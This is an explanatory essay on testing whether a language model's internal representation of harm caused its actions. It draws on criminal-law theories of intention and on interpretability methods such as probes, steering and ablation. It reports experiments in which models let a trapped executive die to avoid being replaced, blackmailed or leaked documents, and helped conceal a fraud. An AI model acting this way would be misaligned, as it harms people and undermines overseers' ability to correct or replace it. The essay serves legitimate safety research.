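# Testing Whether an AI's Representation of Harm Caused Its Action

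## How a language model comes to choose a harmful action, and the case used throughout

Language models now often work as agents that read messages, call software tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose an agent handling a company's alarms cancels a call to the emergency services, and a person dies. Anyone investigating the death would want to know whether the model's internal activity contained the information that a person would be harmed. They would also want to know whether that information helped to cause the cancellation, and how. The model might have cancelled the call because the death would help it achieve its goal, or for another reason despite the death.

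Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers distinguish harm that a person intends from harm that the person only foresees. Under one test, the plan-failure test, an agent intends an effect if its plan would have failed, at least in part, had the effect not occurred. Researchers can try to apply this test to the internals of a language model by changing its representation of harm and checking whether the model still picks the same action.

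A model's behaviour often doesn't show whether it recognised that an action was harmful. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran models from six developers through simulated office work. When a model helped with something harmful, they wanted to know whether it had missed the harm or had seen it and gone ahead. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a founder mislead his investors and rewrote the record of a suspicious payment, but it never wrote that it was concealing a fraud. In a similar run, the same model spotted the problem and refused to send the investors the misleading notice. So it could recognise the harm, but it is harder to say whether it did in the first run. To judge this, the researchers had the model's written reasoning (which they treat with caution, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision), the alternatives open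 to it, and comparisons with similar runs.

### From text to a tool call

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to follow the text so far. The software around it uses the scores to pick one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The computation passes through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe this running total, the residual stream, as the shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of a prompt can come to carry something about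 a person whom the prompt mentioned forty lines earlier. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and builds new information out of what is already there. Apart from some rescaling, the vector after layer L is a plain sum:

h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Here h(0) is the vector for the input token, and a(k) and m(k) are what attention and the MLP add in layer k. Because these contributions are summed, a researcher can experiment by subtracting one, or putting in another, and running the remaining layers on the altered total.

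The numbers that fill these vectors during a run are the model's activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole vector. A feature is a direction or learned unit that responds to an identifiable concept. Multiplying the activation vector by the direction, number by number, and adding the products measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken the concept by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. It is still a hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, but they warn that a direction that works for a concept, such as refusal, need not be the only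 way the model represents that concept. The same caution applies to any direction for harm.

After its last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The difference between two logits shows which of the two tokens the model favors. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) defines a logit margin for situations in which a model must either do harm or lose a goal that its prompt assigned. The margin is the logit of the harmful answer minus the logit of refusal. If the model may give only those two answers and the margin is d, the probability of the harmful one is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 2 gives about 88%, and a margin of −2 gives about 12%. The margin is a more sensitive measure than the action itself. For example,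 an experiment that moves the margin from −4 to −1 raises the probability of harm from about 2% to 27%, but refusal is still the more likely answer.

An agent also acts by writing text. It writes a tool call, a run of tokens that names a program and its inputs, and the surrounding software executes it. The choice to act therefore has a definite starting point. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single verb, one asking the model to execute a task and the other to analyse it. Changing the verb switches the first token between the marker that opens a tool call and ordinary text, and in Qwen3-8B one vector in the residual stream controls that decision. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies which tool the model calls. It averages the model's activations over a few requests for each tool, subtracts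 one average from another, and adds the difference to the activations on new requests. Across eight models, this switched the call to the other tool in 56–78% of held-out tool pairs. The model has therefore already formed its choice before it writes any of the call, and the choice can still be changed at that point.

It is less clear how far a one-token choice can stand in for an agent's conduct. Jaipersaud and Creager inserted either a harmful or a refusing answer token into transcripts of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and then let the model act. The model made the harmful tool call about 98% of the time after the harmful token and about 3% of the time after the refusing token. But that prompt offered two options and required a single call. When the researchers scattered the facts through a simulated mailbox, 84% of runs ended in neither the harmful action nor a refusal. The form of the answer also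 mattered, so experiments about tool calls should measure tool calls. On the same scenarios, the model chose harm in 48% of responses when it described its next step in a sentence and in 74% when it had to issue a tool call.

### Causal paths and mediators

Whether information about harm helped to produce an action is a causal question. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats a neural network as a causal graph that runs from input to output, with arrows from causes to effects. A mediator is a variable between a cause and its effect, through which the cause produces some or all of that effect. In the paper's example, a model refuses a request. The refusal may depend on a concept of toxicity, or on something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Either kind of model would refuse this request,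 but one that uses the concept of toxicity is much more likely to behave sensibly on new requests.

An internal variable lies on the causal path from a fact in the prompt to the action if changing the fact changes the variable, and changing the variable while leaving the prompt alone changes the action. Anyone who can read the model's activations can check the first condition by trying different prompts. Checking the second requires changing the activations directly, usually by activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run with activations from another.

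Suppose the alarm agent cancels the call less often when the prompt mentions a person in danger. The sentence about the person changed the action, but comparing prompts cannot show how. The sentence may have worked through a representation of harm, or the word "trapped" in it may have triggered a habit of caution that has little to do with what happens to anyone.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

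Researchers usually look for a concept inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations. If a probe can tell from the alarm agent's activations that a person will come to harm, the activations contain that information. Barez and colleagues list several reasons why the model may not be using it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and never read by later layers. The probe may have picked up something that often accompanies harm, such as alarming vocabulary. A very flexible probe may even find a pattern in noise. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, and say that a probe cannot support the claim that the model uses the information.

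Experiments have found a gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a final-layer probe, tested only on trials the model had answered wrongly, recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times better than chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. A probe could read the count from final-layer activity, although swapping that activity no longer affected the prediction. Swapping certain middle-layer activity did flip the prediction, although probes could recover little from it. A probe's failure to find a representation of harm would therefore not rule out that such a representation caused the model's action.

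Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) come closer to the safety setting in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. They took an existing probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to decompose activations, to split the model's activations into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

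The 27% figure slightly overstates the contrast. When the researchers ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Shared features still had the higher rate, but probe-only features also had an effect. Of 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", whether or not that made the answer correct. Removing a "truth" signal under instructions to deceive did not make the model honest. This matters for research on harm because a feature's label does not show which way the feature pushes the output.

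### The server-room case

The case used in the following sections adapts an experiment from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the set-up. A model works as a company's email agent and also monitors its emergency alerts. An executive who plans to replace the model gets trapped in a server room where the oxygen is running out, and an automated call for help has to pass through the model, which can cancel it. On average, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

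These figures describe models from the first half of 2025 in a scenario written to leave them few good options. The programmer Simon Willison called it "particularly contrived", and Salib grants that the models may have recognised it as a test, though he adds that they misbehaved less in runs where they suspected one. Lynch and colleagues note in their 2026 follow-up that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The scenario is a poor forecast of what deployed agents will do, but it is useful here because it has few facts and a researcher can change them one at a time.

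Salib, a law professor, thinks the transcripts leave little doubt about purpose, at least in a behaviourist sense. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that stopping the alert would guarantee that the executive could not carry out the wipe. He also notes that models almost never blackmailed or leaked documents in control prompts without a threat of replacement. Neither point is direct evidence of what happened inside the model. Salib acknowledges that written reasoning may not match the computation behind an action. The controls he cites come from the blackmail and espionage tests. Removing the threat also removes the motive, so these controls show that the threat mattered but not what part a representation of harm played.

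The adapted case has two versions. In both, an engineer is trapped in the server room, an emergency call is waiting, and the agent has one tool that cancels the call and another that lets it through. In version A, the engineer is about to replace the agent, and her death would prevent this. In version B, she has no say over the agent, but the agent has a long computing job to finish, and rescuers would have to cut the power to the room, which would end the job. Each version has a harmless counterpart in which the alarm has gone off in an empty room.

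| Prompt | Who is in the room | What cancelling achieves for the agent | Harm from cancelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | The engineer who will replace the agent | She dies, so the replacement does not happen | Her death |
| Twin of A | Nobody; the engineer is at home | Nothing; the replacement goes ahead | None |
| Version B | An engineer with no say over the agent | The power stays on and the job finishes | Her death |
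| Twin of B | Nobody | The power stays on and the job finishes | None |

The engineer's death is a means in version A and a side effect in version B. If she escaped through a back door after the agent had cancelled the call, the plan would fail in A but still succeed in B. Version B's twin, in which the room is empty, removes the harm but keeps the benefit, so comparing the two isolates the harm. Version A's twin removes both, because the benefit in A depends on her death.

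The key measurement is the logit margin between the two tool calls at the first token where they differ. A positive margin means the call to cancel is the more likely of the two.

### Aim, cost and inert knowledge

A harm representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries the information that a person is being harmed or will be. In the server room case, it could be active whatever the agent does, because the engineer is already in danger. The action-harm link is the more specific information that cancelling the call will cause her death. A model that cancels the call may represent either one, and that representation can relate to the choice in three ways.

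With **harm as aim**, the agent chooses the action partly to bring about the harm, as an end or as a means. In version A, such an agent cancels because the engineer will die and her death will prevent the replacement. If it represented her as surviving, it would lose its reason to cancel.

With **harm as cost**, the agent foresees the harm and counts it against the action, but may still act. In version B, the death counts in favour of letting the call through, but the computing job outweighs it. If the representation of harm is weakened, the margin should move further towards cancelling, as it should in the empty room.

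**Inert knowledge of harm** is information that the model holds and that makes no difference to the choice. Perhaps the agent's instructions tell it to clear alerts while a job is running, and it would clear this one whatever its activations carried about the engineer. A probe would still find her there. (A model that never represented the danger at all is a different case, and a probe might help to tell the two apart.)

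The version of the story does not determine which relation holds. Version A makes the engineer's death useful to a plan, but a model that reads it may have no such plan and may cancel the call out of habit, unaffected by its knowledge of the harm. Harm can also be both an aim and a cost. An agent in version A could cancel because the engineer will die, yet be more reluctant to do so than to stop her painlessly. Its representation of harm would then push the margin in both directions. Some behavioural evidence suggests that harm acts as a cost in at least one model. In Jaipersaud and Creager's forced-choice prompts, the harms that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct ranked as more severe moved the margin towards refusal, even though doing the harm was the only way to keep the goal.

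## The plan-failure test and its formal versions

The plan-failure test comes from the philosophy of criminal law, where the question is often whether a defendant who caused a death meant to. The philosopher Antony Duff calls it the test of failure in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. The test is whether the agent would have seen its action as a failure if an effect it expected had not happened.

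Duff's running example is an English criminal case in which Mrs Hyam poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and lit it, hoping to frighten her into leaving town. If the house had not caught fire, or if Mrs Booth had felt no fear, the plan would have failed, so Mrs Hyam intended both the fire and the fear. She also foresaw that the fire was likely to kill or injure someone, but her plan would have worked just as well if everyone had got out.

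An agent can want an effect without intending it. Duff imagines a teacher who fails an essay that deserves to fail, knows that the grade will hurt the student, and is glad of it because she has annoyed him all term. If she turned out not to mind, he would still have done what he set out to do. A favorable reaction to harm is therefore only weak evidence that a person or model acted in order to cause it.

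The test works because intentions are tied to reasons. For Duff, an agent intends a result if it acts because it wants the result and believes that the action might bring it about. He takes "because" to mean that the agent would not have acted this way without that desire and belief, and that it would have taken a much more efficient route to the result if it had seen one. A researcher could test both conditions on the server-room agent in version A, where the trapped engineer is about to replace it. If the agent learns that her death would not stop the replacement, it should no longer try to cancel the call. If it gets a tool that blocks the replacement directly, it should use that tool.

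The first condition has a problem when an agent has two reasons for acting and either would be enough. For example, someone might return a lost wallet to get the reward, but would have returned it anyway because it belongs to someone else. Duff answers that "to get the reward" describes this person's intention incompletely, because they intended to get the reward or to return the property. In the general version of his test, which allows for such mixed motives, an intended effect gives the agent at least part of their reason for acting, and the action at least partly fails if the effect does not occur.

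### Foreseen harm that the agent did not aim at

Duff sorts the effects that an agent foresees into those that gave it a reason to act, those that gave it a reason not to, and those that were irrelevant. This resembles the division between harm as aim, harm as cost and inert knowledge of harm, except that for Duff, whether an effect is a reason against acting depends on what the agent ought to have attended to. An examiner who fails a bad thesis may insist that the student's ruined career is irrelevant to her decision, and a critic may disagree. Similarly, an agent that gave the engineer's death no weight still had a reason to let the call through, but did not respond to that reason.

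Passing the plan-failure test shows only that an AI agent did not aim at the harm. In Duff's terminology, an agent can kill *intentionally* without *intending* to kill. One of his examples is Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. The escape plan did not need those deaths, but if Barrett was certain they would happen, Duff holds him fully responsible for them and thinks such killings should count as murder.

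The test also doesn't distinguish harm as cost from inert knowledge of harm. In version B, where the agent cancels the call to keep its computing job running, the plan succeeds if the engineer escapes, whether or not the agent cared about her. Distinguishing the two cases requires asking whether her death would make the action less of a success. Duff describes a surgeon whose operation will probably kill the patient but is his only chance. If the patient dies, the operation has failed. Duff also describes a bomber who phones in a warning because she intends to explode the bomb, if possible without killing anyone. A death would make her action a partial failure. Similarly, the engineer's death would be a partial failure for an agent in version B that cancelled the call and then asked a colleague to force the door.

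### Harm as a means

A common objection is that the test detects harm an agent wants for its own sake but misses harm it uses as a means. Duff discusses a swindler who poses as a poor widow in a begging letter. The recipient sees through it but sends money anyway. The plan seems to have succeeded without the deception, so the test seems to imply that the swindler never intended to deceive anyone. Duff replies that the test has to use the agent's beliefs at the time of acting. When the swindler posted the letter, he believed he would get nothing unless it deceived the recipient.

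Markoč's (2016) doctoral thesis on whether intentions affect what is morally permissible, *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, discusses the same objection using the example of a terror bomber, a pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. If the enemy surrendered and nobody had died, the pilot would have what he wanted and might well be relieved. Markoč replies that we can't tell from this case what the pilot intended. He may have intended to win by killing civilians, to win by affecting them in some harmless way, or to bomb them without caring whether they lived. Only the first of these plans fails if the civilians survive. Markoč admits that the other two intentions may be just as bad, but says the test was never meant to measure how bad an intention is.

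His reply assumes that anyone who intends a means is drawn to it for more than its usefulness, which he concedes is controversial. Duff's reply does not need that assumption. A pilot who believes that only deaths will end the war intends the deaths, even if he would be pleased to learn later that he was wrong. Duff's rule seems better for an AI agent. Suppose the agent in version A cancels the call, the engineer survives, and the company drops the replacement for an unrelated reason. The agent got what it wanted without her death, but when it cancelled the call, it may have believed that only her death would stop the replacement. In a language model, a test should look for that belief in the activations that produced the tool call.

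Markoč also distinguishes three versions of the test, which can give different answers: whether the plan would have failed without the effect, whether the agent would have tried again, and whether the agent would have been disappointed. A bomber aiming at a munitions factory under thick cloud may treat civilian deaths as a sign that he has hit it, and keep bombing until he sees some. He tries again when nobody dies, but that does not show that he intends the deaths. Similarly, an AI agent that used signs of harm to track its progress could appear to be pursuing harm. The first version handles the bomber case better, because his plan would succeed if the factory were destroyed and nobody died. Markoč treats even a positive answer as necessary but not sufficient for intention, since people sometimes act because an effect will occur without aiming at it.

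### The engineer's death or her absence

In version A, the agent needs the engineer not to carry out the replacement. Her death would achieve this, but so would a month in a coma. One could therefore argue that the agent intended only her absence and that her death was a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In Duff's example, someone beheads a victim to test a new guillotine and then claims not to have intended to kill.

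One reply is that an agent intends whatever its intended effect logically entails. Hiding a corpse entails that nobody buries it, so a person who means to hide a corpse also means to prevent its burial. Duff finds this too narrow. It is debatable whether beheading logically entails death, and if a man blows up an airliner in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo, the passengers' deaths follow from physics rather than logic. Duff considers saying that destroying a plane includes destroying everyone in it, and also that two effects are inseparable if one cannot possibly happen without the other. He is uncertain about this. He thinks the boundary may stay partly indeterminate and that drawing it is sometimes a decision about which actions the law should prohibit.

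Duff's rule about beliefs helps with version A. If the agent expected the engineer to be out of the way only because she would suffocate, its plan relied on her death. A coma it never considered was not part of the plan. But if it represented her only as out of the way, and nothing in its choice depended on how, the claim that it intended her death is weaker. An experimenter therefore has to decide which representation to change. If only the information that she will die is suppressed, the agent might still represent that she will not be at work, and go on cancelling for that reason.

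### Comparing actions in a causal model

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a mathematical definition of intention that can apply to AI systems. They describe a situation as a causal graph with three kinds of variables: the agent's decision, events it may or may not influence, and its utility, which measures how good the result is for the agent. The graph shows the world as the agent believes it to be. A policy is a rule for choosing the decision, and a setting is one way everything random could turn out.

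They build on work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), which compares the agent's policy with another it could have followed. Suppose the effect of the agent's policy on some variable would happen anyway. If the agent would then do at least as well under the other policy, it followed its own policy in order to influence that variable. This does not identify which outcome the agent wanted. For example, a robotic surgeon that operates on a dying patient intends to influence whether the patient lives, but the definition so far does not specify whether it wants him to live or die.

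To fill this gap, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about a particular outcome if it intends to influence the variable and the outcome is the best one for the agent that its policy might produce. Ward and colleagues give the counterexample of a video recommender whose goal is to keep its user watching. It can show him videos that suit his taste or addictive ones. Sometimes he falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the recommender but not one it can cause. The 2018 definition wrongly implies that the recommender intends the viewing that happens while he sleeps and does not intend the viewing that its addictive videos produce.

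Ward and colleagues start from the simpler idea that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still start it if something else were going to destroy Alice's car, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

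The full version is their Definition 6. Write π for the policy that the agent follows, π′ for an alternative, U for total utility, Y for a set of variables and W for the settings in which an experimenter fixes those variables. The central condition is:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed at its π-values in W]

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative, π′, if, in the settings W, the variables in Y took the values they would have under π. If the inequality holds, getting those outcomes was the agent's reason for choosing π over π′.

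The inequality alone counts too many outcomes as intended. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these benefits alone would have persuaded her. As a side effect, the charity also sends her a newsletter. If she could have all three benefits without giving, she would keep her money, so the inequality holds for the set of three. But it also holds for the three benefits plus the newsletter. Ward and colleagues therefore require Y to be minimal, meaning the inequality must fail for every smaller set within Y. This excludes the newsletter, because the inequality holds without it. They also require W to be minimal, which excludes outcomes that would have happened whatever the agent did, such as the sleeping viewer.

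They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph contains a path from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Such a path is not enough to show that the agent intended the outcome. In version A, the engineer's death raises the agent's utility. If her death lowers the agent's utility in version B, both versions still contain a path from cancelling the call through her death to the agent's utility.

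The problem of closeness recurs here because the result depends on the choice of graph. If the engineer's absence depends on her death, then guaranteeing the death also guarantees the absence, and the agent intended both. But the death could be a side effect in a graph where suffocation first makes her unable to work and only later kills her. The definition is meant to apply to the agent's own picture of the world, so applying it requires finding out which graph the agent had.

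### Removing the harm and guaranteeing the harm

Duff's counterfactual differs from the one Ward and colleagues use, though the two are easy to confuse. Duff removes the harm from the action's results and asks whether the plan fails. Ward and colleagues make the harm happen whatever the agent does and ask whether another action becomes just as good.

An example with invented numbers shows how these apply to the server room. Suppose avoiding replacement is worth 10 to the agent in version A, finishing the job is worth 10 in version B, and the engineer's death is worth −3 to the agent in both. Letting the call through saves her and is worth 0, because the replacement goes ahead in A and the job is lost in B.

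| Case | Value of cancelling | Value of letting the call through | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A as written | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| A, but she escapes after the agent cancels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, but she dies whatever the agent does | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Version B as written | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B, but she escapes after the agent cancels | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B, but she dies whatever the agent does | 7 | −3 | 10 |

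In version A, both counterfactuals show that the agent intended her death. If she escapes, cancelling achieves nothing, and if she dies in any case, letting the call through is just as good as cancelling. In version B, both show that the agent did not intend it. The plan works even better if she escapes, and if her death is certain, letting the call through is still much worse than cancelling. The last column also distinguishes harm that the agent counted against the plan from harm that it knew about but gave no weight. Either change reduces the advantage of cancelling when the agent aims at the harm, and increases it when the agent counts the harm against the plan. If the agent gave her death no weight, the difference in version B would be 10 in all three rows.

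The same reasoning applies to an agent that refuses to cancel. If we raise the penalty for the death in version B to 15, cancelling is worth −5 and letting the call through is worth 0, so the agent lets the call through. If the engineer were guaranteed to survive either way, cancelling would be worth 10, and the agent would cancel. By Definition 6, then, the agent let the call through in order to save her.

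Duff's test and Definition 6 can disagree when an agent has several reasons of different strengths. Suppose that the engineer is about to replace the agent and that rescuing her would also end the job. Finishing the job is worth 10, avoiding replacement is worth 4, breaking the rule about emergency calls subtracts 6, and the death itself subtracts nothing. Cancelling the call is then worth 10 + 4 − 6 = 8. If she escapes anyway, the agent finishes its job but is replaced, so its plan has partly failed, and by Duff's test it intended her death. Under Definition 6, letting the call through is worth only 4 if her death is guaranteed, but 10 if the power is guaranteed to stay on. Because 10 exceeds 8, the power alone satisfies the inequality, so no minimal set contains her death and the agent did not intend it.

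Neither answer is obviously wrong. The agent would have cancelled for the sake of the job alone, but it was also counting on her death. A company might well want to know that second fact, so Duff's "at least partial failure" seems the safer standard for an investigation.

The counterfactuals also require different changes to the agent's beliefs. To remove the harm, an experimenter must make the agent believe that nobody will be hurt. To guarantee the harm, the experimenter must keep the belief that the engineer will die and remove only the belief that cancelling affects whether she does. The first change affects both the harm representation and the action-harm link, while the second affects only the link. The effect of simply strengthening a model's representation of harm is therefore hard to interpret. In version B, it might make the model more willing to cancel, because the engineer seems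 certain to die either way, or less willing, because cancelling seems more likely to kill her.

### Oblique intent

Both counterfactuals imply that the agent in version B did not intend to kill the engineer. If the agent were a person, a court might still find that it killed her with a kind of intent. Duff traces the distinction between direct and oblique intention to Jeremy Bentham. Bentham called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was "one of the links in the chain of causes" that led the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person had it in mind and thought it likely but the prospect was not such a link.

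Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) lists requirements for a legal definition of intent for software. As Ward and colleagues summarise the list, an agent must foresee a result to intend it, though it need not think the result likely. Intent depends on the agent's own view of causes and effects, and does not require success. An agent that intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it. Ashton also wants the definition to cover side effects the agent did not desire. His example is a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance and so indirectly intends to murder the people on board.

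Ward and colleagues note that their definition covers only direct intent. To show oblique intent, an investigator of version B would need evidence that the agent expected the engineer to die and cancelled anyway, but not that this expectation influenced its choice. Inert knowledge of harm can therefore matter for oblique intent, though it does not under the plan-failure test. It is doubtful, however, that information a probe can find but the model never uses counts as foresight.

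### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Definition 6 requires knowledge of the agent's beliefs and utility, which nobody can simply look up for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, Definition 13. They treat the system as a function Γ that takes a situation M and returns a policy. The experimenter observes the policy π = Γ(M), fixes some outcomes at the values they have under π, and observes the system again. The agent behaviourally intended those outcomes if its policy changes:

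Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y fixed at its π-values in W)

The sets Y and W must again be minimal. The experimenter does not need to know what the agent wants.

They apply this to software agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. Researchers trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was and stopped heading for the end of the level once the coin was close by, so by Definition 13 it intended to get the coin.

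The behavioural and subjective definitions agree only under strong assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility under every possible change to its situation. It must also keep to its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative. In Version A, cancelling and letting the call through are both worth 7 when the engineer's death is guaranteed. Without the second assumption, an agent that wanted her dead could keep cancelling out of habit, and the behavioural test would miss its intention.

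False positives are at least as likely, because any change in behaviour counts as evidence of intention. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition could attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. They argue that GPT-4, the OpenAI model they tested, is roughly robustly optimal because it adapts to many tasks and instructions. That seems generous, because the model in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments chose harm more often when it had to issue a tool call than when it described its next step, even though no outcome it might have wanted had changed.

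Some of their demonstrations with GPT-4 are still persuasive. In one, they instructed the model to get the user to mention bananas. It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. This control shows that the model was not simply reacting to the name of a fruit. Another demonstration has no such control. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it intended the user to get medical attention. But the added sentence also gives the model other information, such as that the user takes the symptoms seriously and that paramedics will arrive soon, and either could have changed the advice.

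The problem is clearest in a third case. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text into English. The text contained instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and GPT-4 translated it. When the researchers repeated the request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to already know how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. The added sentence was meant to guarantee the outcome that the user knows how to make the explosive. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed, a naive use of Definition 13 implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make C-4.

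Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. If so, it did not intend to teach anyone to make C-4, and the test gave a false positive. They compare this case to a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and runs over a pedestrian without knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the word "C-4" may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they suggest, it may have intended to teach the user after all. The transcripts do not show which explanation is right, since a model would leave out the translation whether it stopped because its goal had already been achieved or because it had just noticed a danger.

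The server-room prompts have the same weakness. Suppose a researcher adds a sentence to version A saying that the engineer will die whatever the agent does. If the agent was cancelling the emergency call so that she would die, it no longer has that reason. But the agent may also learn from the sentence that a person is dying, if it hadn't worked that out from the alarm. It may find the scenario more like a test, or conclude that the call is now pointless. If it then lets the call through, any of these changes could explain why. A researcher who wants to change only the agent's belief about what cancelling will do to the engineer therefore has a reason to try changing that belief inside the model instead of editing the prompt.

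## Finding a model's representation of harm

Before researchers can change the information about the trapped engineer in a model's activations, they have to find where it is represented. They usually propose a candidate, which is a direction or set of directions that seems to track harm, and then check whether it actually tracks something else. Researchers have several ways of finding candidates, but they have mostly used them to study harmful requests from users, and the server-room agent doesn't receive one.

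### Four ways to get a candidate

The simplest method is a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on some prompts that involve harm and some that don't, records the residual stream at one layer L and one token position, and averages each group:

v(L) = mean of h(L) over harmful prompts − mean of h(L) over harmless prompts

The vector v(L) is the candidate direction, and measuring a new prompt's activations along it gives a harm score. The method assumes that harm is the only average difference between the two groups. If the harmful prompts are also ruder or shorter, v(L) will point partly towards rudeness or brevity. Minimal pairs, such as Version B of the server-room case and its empty-room twin, reduce this problem because they differ only in the fact under test.

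A trained probe instead learns from examples that the researcher has labelled. The common linear version estimates the probability of harm as 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))), where w holds a learned weight for each number in the activation vector h, and b is a constant. This method assumes that the labels fit the concept and that no feature easier to learn than the concept also separates the examples. When there are few examples, such a feature nearly always exists. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, fitted a linear classifier to ten harmful and ten ordinary prompts in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. They point out that any linear classifier can perfectly separate 20 points in the 3,584 dimensions of the model's activation vectors. Their classifier's "harm" direction was about 47 degrees from the one given by another standard method, the difference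 of means, at the same layer (a cosine similarity of 0.68).

The third kind of candidate comes from a sparse autoencoder, in which only a few features are active at once. The researcher looks for features that respond to harm. This assumes that the autoencoder has learned a feature for the concept and that the feature's label describes it correctly. Khindkar and Povarova used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and ranked them by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. Removing the top 250 cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but left refusals of questions about the model's own instructions at 100%. The effect was selective, but it took 250 features, so the experiment did not isolate a single feature that represents harm.

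The fourth method starts from the model's output. A researcher looks for a subspace, a small set of directions, where swapping the contents between two runs changes the output as a change in the concept should. A version that needs less computation uses gradients, which show the direction in which a small change to the activations would move the output most. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, computed such gradients for many prompts and kept up to 16 directions that best summarised them. A subspace found this way will affect the output, at least on the prompts used to find it, but it may have nothing to do with harm, and the model may not normally use it. The reasoning can also be circular, because if a researcher picks a subspace for its effect on the agent's tool call, that effect is no evidence that harm changed the call.

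### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

Models learn to refuse most harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may instead separate requests the model will refuse from those it will accept. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the representation of harmfulness from that of refusal in Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B.

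They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last of the fixed formatting tokens that follow every instruction and mark the start of the model's reply. The formatting tokens contain no information about the request, but when the researchers left them out, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 96% to 59% in Llama3, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85% in Llama2.

The main comparison used the models' mistakes. Zhao and colleagues first separately averaged the activations for harmful instructions that a model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. They then took harmful instructions that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, and measured which average each was closer to. One harmless question that Llama3 refused was "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about a trading strategy. At the end of the instruction,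 the activations mostly grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the end of the formatting tokens, they instead grouped by whether the model had refused it. This held in all three models.

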